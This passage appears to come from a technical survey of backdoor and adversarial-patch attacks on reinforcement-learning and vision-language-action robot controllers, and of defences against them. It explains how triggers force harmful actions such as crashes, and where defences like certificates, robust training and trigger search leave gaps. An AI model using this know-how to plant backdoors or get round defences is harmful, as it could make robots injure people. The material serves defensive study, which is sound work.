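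Both Daze theorems describe optimal policies. Rathbun and colleagues argue that because learning algorithms maximise reward, they will also produce policies that meet the adversary's aims. This is reasonable to expect, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

Their results with discrete actions show the gap between optimal and trained policies without a tolerance. An optimal policy would take the exact target action on 100% of triggers. On four Atari games, PPO agents did so on 97.6% to 99.9% of triggers. DQN agents did so on 96.5% of triggers in Q\*bert but only 74.1% in Breakout. Showing the trigger on 1% of training steps instead of 0.3% raised the DQN figure for Breakout to 90.1% and slightly lowered the figure for Q\*bert, to 95.0%.

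Earning nearly the maximum reward is weak evidence that an agent has learned the backdoor, because triggers are rare. Let n be the expected number of triggers per episode, g the smallest cost of a miss, and ε the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of the optimum. Then

share of triggers missed ≤ ε / (n × g).

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and about ten triggers, an optimal agent gets a return of 500, and each missed trigger lowers the return by 2. An agent with a return of 495 has 99% of the maximum but could miss a quarter of the triggers, and one with a return of 480 could miss them all. Ordinary training runs can differ by more than this 4% gap. For Rathbun and colleagues' clean PPO agents on Hopper, the standard deviation of the return was 14% of the average.

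The theorems also hold for a penalty of any positive length, but in practice success on Hopper depended heavily on that length, so a tester can't infer from the theorems which settings will work.

### The process in the proof and the algorithm in the experiments

The algorithm that Rathbun and colleagues ran differs from the process in their proof. The theoretical process spares the agent if its error is at most τ. The algorithm multiplies the error by k first, and spares the agent only if

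k × error ≤ τ.

They list k = 8 but give no separate value for this threshold. If it is the same 0.2 that they used to measure success, the agent has to come within 0.025 of the target to avoid the penalty. With six action components, the target set in training would then be 8⁶ (about 262,000) times smaller than the target set in the test. An agent could lose control on every trigger in training and still score 100% in the test.

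Changing k would also change the target set. With the same threshold, k = 1 gives a cutoff of 0.2 and k = 16 gives 0.0125. The higher success rates at larger k therefore came despite a smaller target set during training.

After a hit, the theoretical process immediately carries out the action the agent would have taken without the trigger. The algorithm instead returns the unmarked state and waits for the agent's next action, which takes an extra step. When later rewards are discounted, this delay reduces the return.

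Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the robot's expected total reward is 8, and the extra step itself earns nothing. A hit is then worth 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. If one random action lowers that total by only 0.05, a small miss is worth 8 − 0.05 = 7.95, so the robot does better by staying just outside the target set.

Rathbun and colleagues write that the algorithm's graded penalty doesn't compromise their theoretical results. That holds for the complete algorithm only if a random action reduces reward more than the delay does. It probably does for a legged robot that falls easily, but a tester should check this condition for a slow or stable machine.

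### When a near miss matters

Whether the difference between an exact and an approximate hit matters depends on how quickly the consequences change with the action. Luo and colleagues' assumption that similar actions have similar values puts a limit on this. If L is the most that the value can change per unit of action, then for any action a in the target set,

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, a†)| ≤ L × τ.

With L = 2 and τ = 0.05, missing the target by up to 0.05 on one step changes the expected total reward by at most 0.1. Missing by up to 0.05 on each of ten steps changes it by at most 1, provided the same limit holds in every state the agent visits.

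The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose the exact target action causes an expected harm of 5 on some scale, and harm changes by at most 2 per unit of action. Every action within 0.05 of the target then causes a harm of at least 4.9, so a defence that prevents only the exact action achieves almost nothing. If the operator can tolerate a harm of 4, every action less than (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5 from the target is unacceptable. The defender has to exclude a larger region when harm changes more slowly with the action.

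Contacts and collisions break this smoothness. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that losses in real problems often have discontinuities, and Luo and colleagues' slider has one at each end of its rail. From a position of 0.5, an action of 0.25 takes the slider exactly to the end and gives a reward of 0.25. An action of 0.26 takes it over the edge, gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. This change of 0.01 in the action changes the immediate reward by 1.25, so L is at least 125. At Luo and colleagues' tolerance of 0.0625, the limit on the change in value is then about 8, while a whole episode can earn at most 10.

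Near such an edge, an action that narrowly misses the target can be much more or much less harmful than the target itself. In the earlier staircase example, a robot that holds the target action (0.15, 0.15) for one second stops 2.5 centimetres short of the edge. The command (0.2, 0.2), which is within a tolerance of 0.05, takes it to the edge. A safety test of only the exact target would miss this danger.

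A defender therefore has to rule out the whole target set, and choose that set by checking the actions around the target as well as the target itself. For an interior target, a proof that the controller never outputs exactly a† is worthless, because even an undefended Gaussian policy satisfies it with probability 1. The defender instead needs a proof that a deterministic policy's action stays more than τ from the target under every permitted observation or, for a noisy policy, an upper bound on the probability that the action lands in the target set.

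## Checking whether the machine carries out the action

The guarantees and nearly all the success rates so far describe the commanded action, a list of numbers that several layers of software and hardware turn into motion. Each layer can change the result, so an attack that succeeds every time when measured on the policy's output can still fail on the real robot. An attack can also miss the target action and still cause the crash the adversary wanted.

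### From the policy's output to the motor

Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, followed most of this path on a real robot arm. They trained more than 250 PPO agents in simulation to reach for a point or push a wooden box, using 13 definitions of the action. They then ran the best three policies for each definition on a seven-joint Franka arm.

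**Scaling** converts the policy's output into physical units, and it goes wrong when the conversion factor is wrong. An output of 1 usually stands for a limit such as top speed. If the simulator assumed a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and the operator has capped the real robot at 0.3, the target action (1, 1) moves the robot 40% more slowly than the adversary planned.

In some of the 13 definitions, the output changes the current target instead of setting a new one. The controller adds c × a × Δt, where a is the output, Δt is the length of a step and c is a constant, and then **clips** the result to the allowed range. Suppose the two-wheeled robot works this way, and each output of 1 raises the target speed by 0.2. The policy needs five such outputs in a row to go from rest to full speed. If the controller builds on its previous target, a single output of 1 still has a lasting effect,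 because an output of 0 afterwards leaves the new target speed in place.

**Smoothing and rate limits** can also change an action before the machine carries it out. Aljalbout and colleagues passed every type of command except raw torque through a 5 Hz low-pass filter, which damps fast changes, and a rate limiter, which caps how quickly a command can change. Their policies acted 60 times a second, so if the filter is first-order, about 41% of a sudden change gets through by the end of one step. A rate limiter's error depends on the size of the change. With a cap of 0.2 per step, a change of 0.1 passes unaltered, but going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5) takes five steps.

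A simulator may not include the real machine's rate limiter. When Aljalbout and colleagues added the rate limiter to their simulator, learning became much worse. They attribute this to the next state depending on earlier commands, which broke the assumption that it depends only on the current state and action. An attack that works in simulation may therefore not have been tested with a rate limiter before it is used on the real machine.

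**The low-level controller** compares the target with the measured state and sets the motor torque. For position and velocity commands, Aljalbout and colleagues used

torque = K × (target position − position) + D × (target velocity − velocity),

which makes each joint behave like a spring with a damper. A loaded spring settles short of its target. If K is 100 newton-metres per radian and the joint carries an extra load of 5 newton-metres, it settles 0.05 radians, or about 3°, from the target position, however exact the command was.

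### How long a wheel takes to respond

The motor adds a lag. In a simple model, the gap between a wheel's speed and its command shrinks by the same factor in every step. Suppose the robot's wheels have a time constant of 0.15 seconds, meaning that they close about 63% of the gap in that time. The controller sends a command every 0.05 seconds, twice as often as in the earlier examples. If the command jumps from rest to full speed, the share of full speed after n steps is

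1 − e^(−n × 0.05 / 0.15).

| Steps | Share of full speed | Distance covered | Distance without lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.4 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 2 | 49% | 1.4 cm | 5 cm |
| 3 | 63% | 2.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 4 | 74% | 4.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 5 | 81% | 6.4 cm | 12.5 cm |

The policy's output hits the target (1, 1) on the first step, but the wheels come within 0.2 of it only after five. For a time constant T and a starting gap D, the number of steps is

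(T / Δt) × ln(D / τ), rounded up.

Reaching a tolerance of 0.05 takes nine steps, and going from full reverse to within 0.2 of full speed ahead takes seven. No finite number of steps reaches a tolerance of zero, so even an exact guarantee about the policy's output guarantees the wheels' motion only approximately.

If the command returns to zero after one step, the wheels peak at 28% of full speed and then slow down. The robot moves 4 millimetres during the step and 2.5 centimetres in total. The lag spreads this movement over a longer time but doesn't change the total distance. A one-step attack like the one Dai and colleagues tested would still achieve little unless the robot was already at the edge of a drop.

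A pure delay instead shifts the whole response in time. If commands arrive 0.1 seconds late, a robot travelling at half a metre per second covers another 5 centimetres before it starts to respond. Delay also distorts the scoring, because a wheel that reproduces every command perfectly but late will appear inaccurate whenever the command changes. A tester should therefore estimate the delay and shift the log to correct for it.

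Motors also saturate. On a slope or with a weak battery, the robot might reach only 70% of its nominal top speed, so its wheels would never come within 0.2 of (1, 1). Motors are therefore most likely to fall short of boundary targets, which are often the easiest for a policy to output. An interior target such as (0.5, −0.5) leaves the motors some reserve.

The last source of error is the robot's contact with its surroundings. A robot commanded to drive straight ahead at full speed doesn't move if it is against a wall, and it drifts about 10 centimetres sideways in two seconds if one wheel slips and delivers 5% less speed than the other.

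Friction can also make a range of commands produce exactly the same motion. If the wheels don't turn for any command between −0.05 and 0.05, the robot stands still whenever both wheel commands fall in that range, even though a Gaussian policy has zero probability of outputting exactly (0, 0).

### Why the type of command matters

Aljalbout and colleagues found that success in simulation was a poor predictor of success on the real arm. The table gives their results for the five basic types of command. To measure the replay error, they recorded the commands from a real run, replayed them in the simulator without the policy, and compared the joint angles between the two runs.

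| The action sets | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Replay error | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 100% | 6% | 13° | 87% | 4% |
| Joint velocities | 100% | 100% | 2° | 97% | 90% |
| Joint torques | 100% | 64% | 30° | 40% | too dangerous to run |
| Hand position | 99% | 25% | 9° | 100% | 57% |
| Hand velocity | 100% | 43% | 20° | 99% | 73% |

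Torque commands had the largest replay error because no feedback loop outside the policy corrects for differences between the simulated and the real arm. Joint-position policies failed because they broke a motion limit, such as maximum acceleration, on every step, which made the safety mechanisms keep altering their commands.

Aljalbout and colleagues also measured tracking error, the distance between the target and the state one step later, as a share of the whole range. For the wheel in the example, it is 0.72 / 2 = 36% after the first step. Types of command with a lower tracking error generally transferred better to the real arm. One variant of joint-position control had a replay error of only 2° but succeeded in 69% of real reaching attempts, so a low replay error alone was not enough for good transfer.

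These results are for ordinary tasks, but an adversary's target action has to pass through the same filters, controllers and motors. The same backdoor could therefore be dangerous on a machine that takes velocity commands and ineffective on one that takes position commands.

### Daze on two real robots

Rathbun and colleagues ran agents poisoned with Daze on a TurtleBot2, a small wheeled research robot, and a Fetch, a larger wheeled robot with an arm. They describe this as the first transfer of a reinforcement learning backdoor from a simulator to robot hardware.

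The TurtleBot2 had to let another robot cross an intersection before crossing it. The Fetch had to carry a ball on a plate to a table 3 metres away. The target action for both was (1, 1), which drives the TurtleBot2's two wheels forward at full speed and turns the Fetch sharply left at full speed.

Both policies used the last eight images from a depth camera, each 84 × 84 pixels. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam that hung from the ceiling in front of the robot. In simulation, Rathbun and colleagues had slightly varied the trigger's position, size and depth values to help the agents recognise the real one. They also built the real and simulated arenas to nearly the same size, with flat walls to hide the background. They found that the extra noise in the real images had little effect on the policies.

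Without the foam, the TurtleBot2 waited and crossed safely. With the foam in view, it drove forward, hardly turned and hit the other robot. In one video, it begins to stop before the trigger appears, then drives on and collides. The Fetch normally used a range of turning speeds to keep the ball balanced. With the foam in view, it turned left almost all the time, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

The success rates given earlier for these two tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from simulation. Rathbun and colleagues give no success rate for the real robots. Their hardware evidence is videos and histograms of forward and turning speed from two runs per task, apparently one with the trigger and one without. Two successes in two attempts would be consistent with a true rate as low as 22%, and a demonstration video may not show every attempt.

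The histograms may not show measured motion either, because Rathbun and colleagues describe them as recorded velocities in one place and as action histograms in another. If they show commands, they are evidence that the policy recognised the foam through a real camera, and only the videos show that the robot carried out the action. The TurtleBot2 histograms also plot forward and turning speed separately, so they can't show which speeds occurred together or how often both wheels were within 0.2 of the target.

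Testing a clean agent with the foam in view would have been a useful control, because a clean Fetch agent might also turn when an unfamiliar object appears in front of it. The TurtleBot2 result is harder to explain this way, since an agent avoiding the foam would be unlikely to drive straight towards it.

The hardware runs provide evidence that the policy can sustain a harmful command, which the simulated success rates don't measure. In Daze's training algorithm, the simulator never returns two triggered observations in a row, and the success rate scores each triggered state separately. In the hardware runs, the real foam stayed in view for many steps. A crash requires the policy to keep giving the harmful command long enough for the wheels to respond, and the videos show both robots moving harmfully for that long.

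### Patches on real robot arms

Physical tests of patches on vision-language-action models have included more trials, but they mostly measure task failure. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed a printed patch 18 centimetres square in view of a real ROKAE arm and ran 50 trials per condition. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

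Wang and colleagues' method chooses a direction for the arm, the one out of 100 candidates that would bend its path most sharply. They measured directions only in simulation, where the first action the model predicted after the patch appeared was mostly 30° to 60° away from its normal one. These angles show how far the patch pushed the model off course, but not how close the model came to the chosen direction or where the real arm went.

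Task failures under an optimised patch also need to be compared with failures under a random one. In simulated tests in *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a random patch cut one model's average success from 95.5% to about 62%. The best optimised patch cut it to 32.5%, so a random patch alone produced more than half of that drop. Wang and colleagues report no such control for the real arm.

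*One Patch, Many Policies* also distinguishes forcing a wrong action from choosing which object the robot mishandles. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) used a printed patch to produce a more specific outcome on a real SO-101 arm. When instructed to pick up a toy bee, the arm instead picked up a watch, as the adversary intended, in 8 of 15 trials. A patch from a rival method, Action Attack, succeeded in 4 of 15. These results are good evidence that an adversary can choose a physical outcome, but weak evidence that one method works better than the other, because a difference this large would occur about a quarter of the time if both were equally effective.

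Han and colleagues came closest to testing a target action on a real arm. They made their Franka arm freeze, and also made it move forward when it shouldn't have. Han and colleagues mark the arm's position in pictures of successive frames but report no speeds or distances. Freezing is also an especially easy target action to achieve, since friction and the low-level controller can hold an arm still despite small errors in the command.

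Some published tables make the physical evidence look stronger than it is. Han and colleagues report a "physical" success rate of 79.3% for their black-box attack, but they measured it in a simulator, using patches made with a model trained on recordings of real robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses "physical" in the same way. Its tests on a real robot covered three tasks with three repetitions, and the robot failed every attempt.

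*When Robots Obey the Patch* suggests that smoothing and mechanical redundancy on real robots partly compensate for bad decisions, and that this helps explain why its "physical" patches did less damage. Smoothing probably helps, as the filter and wheel examples suggest. But effects on real robots can't explain the difference in damage, because both sets of patches were tested on simulated robots.

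### Precise targets and coarse ones

Physical imprecision makes it harder for an adversary to produce a precise movement. Suppose the adversary wants the two-wheeled robot to turn by 115° and makes it output (0.5, −0.5) for one second. Starting from rest with the same lag as before, the robot turns only 97° in that second. Slipping wheels add an error that varies between attempts, and the policy may start correcting the robot's heading as soon as the attack stops.

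Because the lag is the same every time, an adversary can get the full 115° by holding the command for another 0.15 seconds. Slip is harder to plan for, unless the adversary can watch the robot and adjust the attack.

Coarse targets don't need this much care. In the earlier staircase example, the robot faces an edge 10 centimetres away and the target is (1, 1). With the lag, it reaches the edge after 0.33 seconds instead of 0.2. The slowest command that gets it there within a second rises from 0.2 to about 0.24, so the tolerance shrinks only from 0.8 to 0.76. If the staircase is wide, a few centimetres of sideways drift don't matter.

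The operator's testing also tends to favour the adversary. A controller that can't make the machine follow its commands will usually fail at its task, and nobody will deploy it. Deployed machines therefore tend to carry out commands fairly well, including harmful ones. This argument is weaker for extreme targets, because normal operation may never test how the machine responds to a sudden demand for full power.

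Imprecise execution therefore does little to prevent an attacker from causing a crash. How well it prevents an attacker from forcing a precise movement is still unknown, because none of these physical trials had a specific intermediate speed or angle as its target and measured how close the machine came to it.

### What to log

A hardware test should record three quantities at every step, on a common clock, and score each against its own tolerance. The table uses the staircase example.

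| Quantity | Where to record it | Target and tolerance | What a miss suggests, if the earlier stages hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy output | after any noise and clipping | (1, 1), within 0.2 per wheel | the attack did not control the policy |
| Command sent | at the motor driver | 0.5 m/s per wheel, within 0.1 m/s | scaling, smoothing or a rate limit changed the action |
| Measured motion | wheel sensors and an external camera | at least 10 cm forward within one second | lag, saturation or contact prevented the movement |

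The external camera matters because wheel sensors keep counting when the wheels spin in place.

Before attacking the policy, the tester should send the target command straight to the motor driver several times, with the robot somewhere safe. This shows how well the machine can carry out the exact command. If the wheels come within tolerance on only 60% of steps, a low attack score may reflect the motors' limits rather than the policy's resistance. The tester can also replay the logged commands in the simulator, as Aljalbout and colleagues did, to see how much of the error comes from differences between the simulated and the real machine.

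The main test needs the same control runs as a test in simulation, such as a run of a clean agent with the trigger in view or, for a patch attack, a run with a harmless patch.

Results should include how long each attack lasted, because the duration changes the score. Suppose the robot starts from rest and the policy outputs exactly (1, 1) for one second, or 20 steps. With the lag from the example, the wheels are within 0.2 of full speed at the end of 16 of those steps, a hit rate of 80%. If the attack lasts only five steps, the wheels' hit rate is 20%, even though the policy still outputs exactly (1, 1) at every step.

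## Limiting how far an adversary can move the action

No single defence covers every route of attack, so an operator has to match defences to the attacks that succeeded in testing.

| Route | Defence | What it limits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered commands | Training against an opponent that changes commands | the reward lost to the changes | the target command can still reach the motors |
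| Disturbed observations | Smoothness penalties and Lipschitz networks | how far the output moves per unit of disturbance | large disturbances, such as patches |
| Poisoned data | Several policies trained on separate data | the influence of each forged episode | corrupted simulators |
| Backdoors | Searching for triggers and replanning | the response to known triggers | triggers that the search misses |
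| All of these | A filter on commands | the commands that reach the motors | harmful commands that the filter allows |

### Training with an opponent that alters commands

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained agents together with an opponent that interferes with their actions in one of two ways. In the first, the opponent's action b replaces the agent's action a with probability α, like a sudden push. In the second, the machine always receives the weighted average (1 − α)a + αb, which resembles a steady force such as extra weight.

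With α = 0.1, the first model lets the opponent replace the robot's command with any other on about a tenth of steps. The second model is much more restrictive. If the robot outputs (0.5, 0.5), its right wheel receives at least 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the opponent can't get close to (0.5, −0.5).

Training teaches the agent to avoid situations in which interference is harmful, for example by keeping further from a staircase, but it doesn't change either limit.

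Tessler and colleagues built their method on DDPG. They tested the trained agents on simulated robots with altered masses, and with some of the agent's actions replaced by random ones. In most tasks, both versions of the method did better than ordinary DDPG, even without interference. The first version did worse at balancing a pole, possibly because the opponent was too strong for the agent to learn the task. These tests show robustness to unfamiliar conditions and random errors, which are easier to withstand than a deliberate attack.

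Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, dispense with the separate opponent. They assume that an adversary can shift each component of the command by up to ε, and train an extra critic to estimate the return if the worst such shift happens at every later step:

Q_adv(s, a) = reward + γ × the average over next states s′ of the lowest Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) with |δ| ≤ ε.

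Here a′ is the agent's next action, γ is the discount factor, and projected gradient descent finds the worst shift δ. The policy then learns to increase a weighted mix of its ordinary and worst-case returns. Nie and colleagues prove that this process converges to the policy with the best worst-case return if every update is exact. With neural networks, the process is an approximation.

The table shows average returns without an attack and under the strongest attack they tested. OA-TD3 is their method applied to TD3.

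| Task | TD3 | TD3 trained with random noise | Tessler and colleagues' methods | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 5,330 → 2,130 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 3,830 → 1,064 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,887 → 778 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 11,167 → 2,902 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

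OA-TD3 did best throughout, but the attack still cut its return by between 54% and 75%. On Walker2d, training with random noise gave three-quarters of OA-TD3's improvement under attack. The PPO version held up better on Hopper, where the attack reduced its return from 3,413 to 2,575, compared with a drop from 3,180 to 1,473 for ordinary PPO.

Tessler and colleagues' methods did far worse here than in their own tests. Tuning may be part of the reason, since they chose their settings on Hopper, the task in this table where their methods come closest to TD3's normal return.

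### What training on reward leaves out

Both methods prepare the agent for an adversary that minimises reward. In theory, this also limits the damage from an adversary with a target action, because the worst case covers everything that adversary could do with the same budget. If the robot's expected return is 8 and the worst permitted interference lowers it to 6.5, a targeted attack can't lower it by more than 1.5.

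However, this training protects only what the reward measures. If the reward function ignores people, driving into someone may reduce the robot's reward by only 0.5, so the training does little to make that command harder for an adversary to force.

Neither paper tests a targeted attack, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on observations. Bai and colleagues write that targeted attacks often get past reward-based defences. Yamabe and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, using the best of six attacks against each defence. One defence was ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an adversary to lower the agent's reward.

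ATLA reduced the average return the adversary earned on its own task only from 3,229 to 2,849. When the adversary wanted the arm to pull a handle, ATLA cut that return from 4,268 to 532, but on four of the ten tasks the adversary did better against ATLA than against an undefended agent. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that resists reward-lowering attacks will also resist attacks that steer it toward a chosen behaviour.

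### Making the policy less sensitive to observations

A smoothness penalty needs no guess about what the adversary wants. During training, it penalises the policy according to how much its action distribution can change when the observation changes slightly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance m apart, it is

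m² / (2σ²).

If a disturbance moves the mean action for one wheel by 0.1 and the policy's standard deviation σ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. If σ is 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.125. A policy that learns its own σ can thus reduce the penalty by becoming noisier, without becoming less sensitive to the disturbance. The mean still moves by 0.1 if the operator then switches off the noise, so a tester should measure that movement directly.

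Yamabe and colleagues prove that the size of these changes in the action distribution limits the adversary's gain, whatever policy it targets. Earlier changes count more in the bound because they affect every later step. Their defence, time-discounted robust training (TDRT), therefore multiplies the penalty at step t by γᵗ. They compared it with SA-PPO, which applies the same penalty at every step. The table gives the adversary's best return on its own task, so lower is better for the defender.

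| Adversary's task | No defence | ATLA | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 485 | 482 |
| Open window | 566 | 586 | 272 | 254 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open drawer | 1,556 | 1,158 | 403 | 378 |
| Close faucet | 3,409 | 4,108 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| Open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 1,888 | 1,928 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 532 | 10 | 7 |
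| Lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 478 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 787 | 691 |

The scores near 1,900 are less alarming than they look, because random disturbances alone gave the adversary 1,865 for pressing the machine's handle and 1,372 for opening the faucet when the agent was undefended.

TDRT matched SA-PPO on most tasks and had a higher benign return on all ten, by 28% on average. It failed badly on the drawer task, where the attack worked as well as it did with no defence. SA-PPO stopped that attack almost completely, but Yamabe and colleagues link this to a large drop in its normal performance.

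Discounting also leaves late steps exposed. If γ is 0.99, the penalty has 37% of its initial weight after 100 steps and 5% after 300. This weighting makes sense if the adversary's gains matter less the later they come, but a fall down the stairs is just as harmful at step 300 as at step 1. An operator should therefore test attacks that begin late in an episode. Yamabe and colleagues also note that TDRT lacks a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted disturbance can succeed.

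### Certifying that a target is out of reach

Most certificates for individual actions rely on the agent choosing from a list. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, provide a clear example with their method, SortRL. Their network gives each action a score, and its structure ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change in any input. A disturbance of ε can lower the best score by at most ε and raise the second-best by at most ε. The agent's choice is therefore safe if

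gap between the two best scores > 2ε.

With a gap of 0.3, no disturbance smaller than 0.15 can change the action. CROP, a 2022 certification method, averages each action's estimated value over noisy copies of the observation and then uses a similar gap.

SortRL's robust radius is the largest disturbance that leaves the decision unchanged. Continuous actions have no second-best action to measure against, and the radius is essentially zero for any policy that responds smoothly to its inputs. Even a tiny disturbance that moves a wheel speed from 0.5 to 0.5001 changes the decision. Clipped outputs are an exception. If a policy's raw output is 1.3 and the limit is 1, the command stays at 1 until a disturbance lowers the raw output by more than 0.3.

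A useful certificate for continuous actions has to allow small changes and exclude the target set. Let L be the most that the policy's output can move per unit of disturbance, known as its Lipschitz constant, and let D be the distance between its normal action and the target. A disturbance of size ε can bring the action no closer to the target than D − Lε, so the target is unreachable when

Lε < D − τ.

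Suppose L = 4, ε = 0.05, D = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. The output can move by at most Lε = 0.2, which is less than D − τ = 0.3, so the certificate holds. It would also hold for any other disturbance below 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. L, D and τ must use the same measure of distance, and L and ε must use the same measure of disturbance.

One way to obtain L is to build it into the network, as SortRL does. The same kind of network could output wheel speeds instead of scores, although Nie, Ji and colleagues tested only discrete actions. Another way is to average the policy's output over random noise in its inputs. If every output lies between −1 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ς, each component of the average has

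L ≤ √(2/π) / ς ≈ 0.8 / ς

for disturbances measured by Euclidean distance. Noise of 0.2 gives L ≈ 4, whatever the network looks like inside. The controller has to estimate the average from many samples at every step, and the policy has to work well with noisy inputs.

This certificate is much weaker for images. If an adversary changes each of 21,168 pixel values by the same small amount, the Euclidean size of the disturbance is about 145 times that amount. To keep it below 0.075, each value could change by only 0.0005, or about an eighth of one brightness level, whereas SEBA's adversary could change each value by eight levels.

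Even when the arithmetic works, the certificate has limits:

- **It covers the policy's mean, so noise can still produce a hit.** In the example, the mean stays at least 0.3 from the target in some component. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 can still put that component within 0.2 of its target on up to 16% of steps. With a standard deviation of 0.05, this falls to 2.3%.
- **It applies to one state.** If it holds on 97% of logged steps, an adversary can wait for the other 3%. It can also use permitted changes to steer the robot towards states that the log doesn't contain.
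- **It conflicts with sharp reactions.** A robot that must go from full speed to a stop when one range reading changes by 0.05 needs an L of at least 20. With ε = 0.05, the output could then move by 1, and the certificate in the example would fail.
- **It doesn't cover large triggers.** UNIDOOR's trigger can set an input to 5. With L = 4, such a change could move the output across its whole range.

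A failed certificate also doesn't prove that an attack exists. In the earlier example with two inputs, L was 3 and an adversary with a budget of 0.1 tried to move the robot from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.8). Lε and D are both 0.3, so the certificate fails, but the closest reachable command is about 0.13 from the target on each wheel.

### Certificates on total reward

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies a lower limit on an agent's average return instead of a limit on its actions. It adds Gaussian noise to the agent's observations, records the returns from many episodes, and calculates how low the average could fall under a disturbance of a given total size. The agents it studies choose from discrete actions.

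This kind of certificate does not rule out a forced action if the agent's expected return stays at or above the guaranteed minimum. In the first example, one step of full reverse lowered the robot's expected return from 8 to 6, so an adversary could force that action without violating a guarantee of at least 6.

Mu and colleagues also limit the disturbance over a whole episode, whereas the certificate above limits it at each step. A disturbance of 0.05 on each of 400 steps has a Euclidean total of 0.05 × √400 = 1, so a certificate for a total of 0.05 covers only one such step.

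### Containing poisoned data

Defending against poisoned records requires a different limit, on how much each record can influence the trained policy. One approach is to divide the recorded episodes among 11 groups, train a policy on each group with a fixed random seed, and take the median of the policies' outputs for each action component. A forged episode can corrupt only the policy trained on its group.

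If an adversary has corrupted at most three of the 11 policies, the median that clean training would have produced lies between the third-lowest and ninth-lowest outputs that the operator now sees. If these are 0.42 and 0.58 for the left wheel and the current median is 0.5, the poisoning has moved that wheel's command by at most 0.08. This certificate works for continuous actions because it limits how far the command can move.

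But the guarantee covers very few forged episodes. With 11 groups, six forgeries could corrupt a majority if each fell in a different group. Baffle altered 10% of episodes, which would be 100 in a dataset of 1,000. Withstanding that many would take 201 groups of about five episodes each, and five episodes are too few to learn most tasks.

The method also doesn't help when all the data come from one corrupted simulator, or when an adversary edits the finished model, as in TrojanTO.

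### Checking the simulator

An operator can build the simulator from reviewed source code and control later changes to reduce the risk of corruption. The operator can check more directly by logging the state and the agent's action during training, repeating individual steps in an independently obtained simulator, and comparing the next states.

Daze should be easy to detect this way, because the simulator doesn't carry out the agent's action after showing the trigger. If it shows the trigger on 1% of steps, a random sample of 300 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one step with the trigger.

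The check requires the full simulated state, since a camera image isn't enough to repeat a step. The two simulators must also produce closely matching results, particularly for contacts, where small differences grow quickly. The log has to come from the real training run, because a malicious simulator could run correctly during an audit.

### Searching a finished agent for triggers

An operator who can't inspect the training can only look for a backdoor in the finished agent. Many methods for finding one need clean data, which a corrupted simulator can't be trusted to supply. The table follows the classification in *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026).

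| Defence | Approach | Needs clean data | Needs the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | reconstructs the trigger, then retrains | yes | yes |
| Provable Defense | projects observations into a safe subspace | yes | no |
| BIRD | regularises the network's activations during retraining | yes | yes |
| Universal Trojan signatures | classifies agents using labelled clean and backdoored examples | yes | yes |
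| Activation monitoring | looks for unusual neuron activity | yes | yes |
| PolicyCleanse | trains a second agent to find triggers, then retrains the first | no | yes |
| SHINE | reconstructs patch triggers, then retrains | no | yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | searches for triggers, then replans | no | no |

An operator needs an independent source of clean data, such as the physical machine, to use any of the first five. SHINE removes that requirement, but Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance, even after corresponding with its first author.

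Plan2Cleanse treats the search as a planning problem. In games between two simulated robots, it tries sequences of moves by the opponent and keeps those that most reduce the victim's reward. At each point, it either samples a new move at random or tries one close to the best move so far. It then replays promising sequences to check whether they reliably cause failure.

When Plan2Cleanse detects a move close to one of the triggers it found while the agent is operating, it simulates several alternative actions and takes the one with the highest predicted return. Otherwise it doesn't change the policy's actions, so the agent's normal performance stays the same.

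In the Humanoid game, Plan2Cleanse found a trigger in 99.7% of runs, compared with 60.9% for PolicyCleanse and 3.0% for random search. In the Ant game it succeeded in 94.6% of runs, but random search succeeded in 58.6%, so those triggers were fairly easy to find. For the least responsive backdoors in a simulated wireless network, Plan2Cleanse found a trigger in 73.5% of runs and PolicyCleanse in 12.1%. Plan2Cleanse reported no triggers in clean agents.

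Replanning raised the Humanoid agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won only 47.0%, so some of this improvement probably came from planning ahead rather than removing the backdoor. On Ant, Plan2Cleanse had a win rate of 31.3%, lower than PolicyCleanse's 40.3%.

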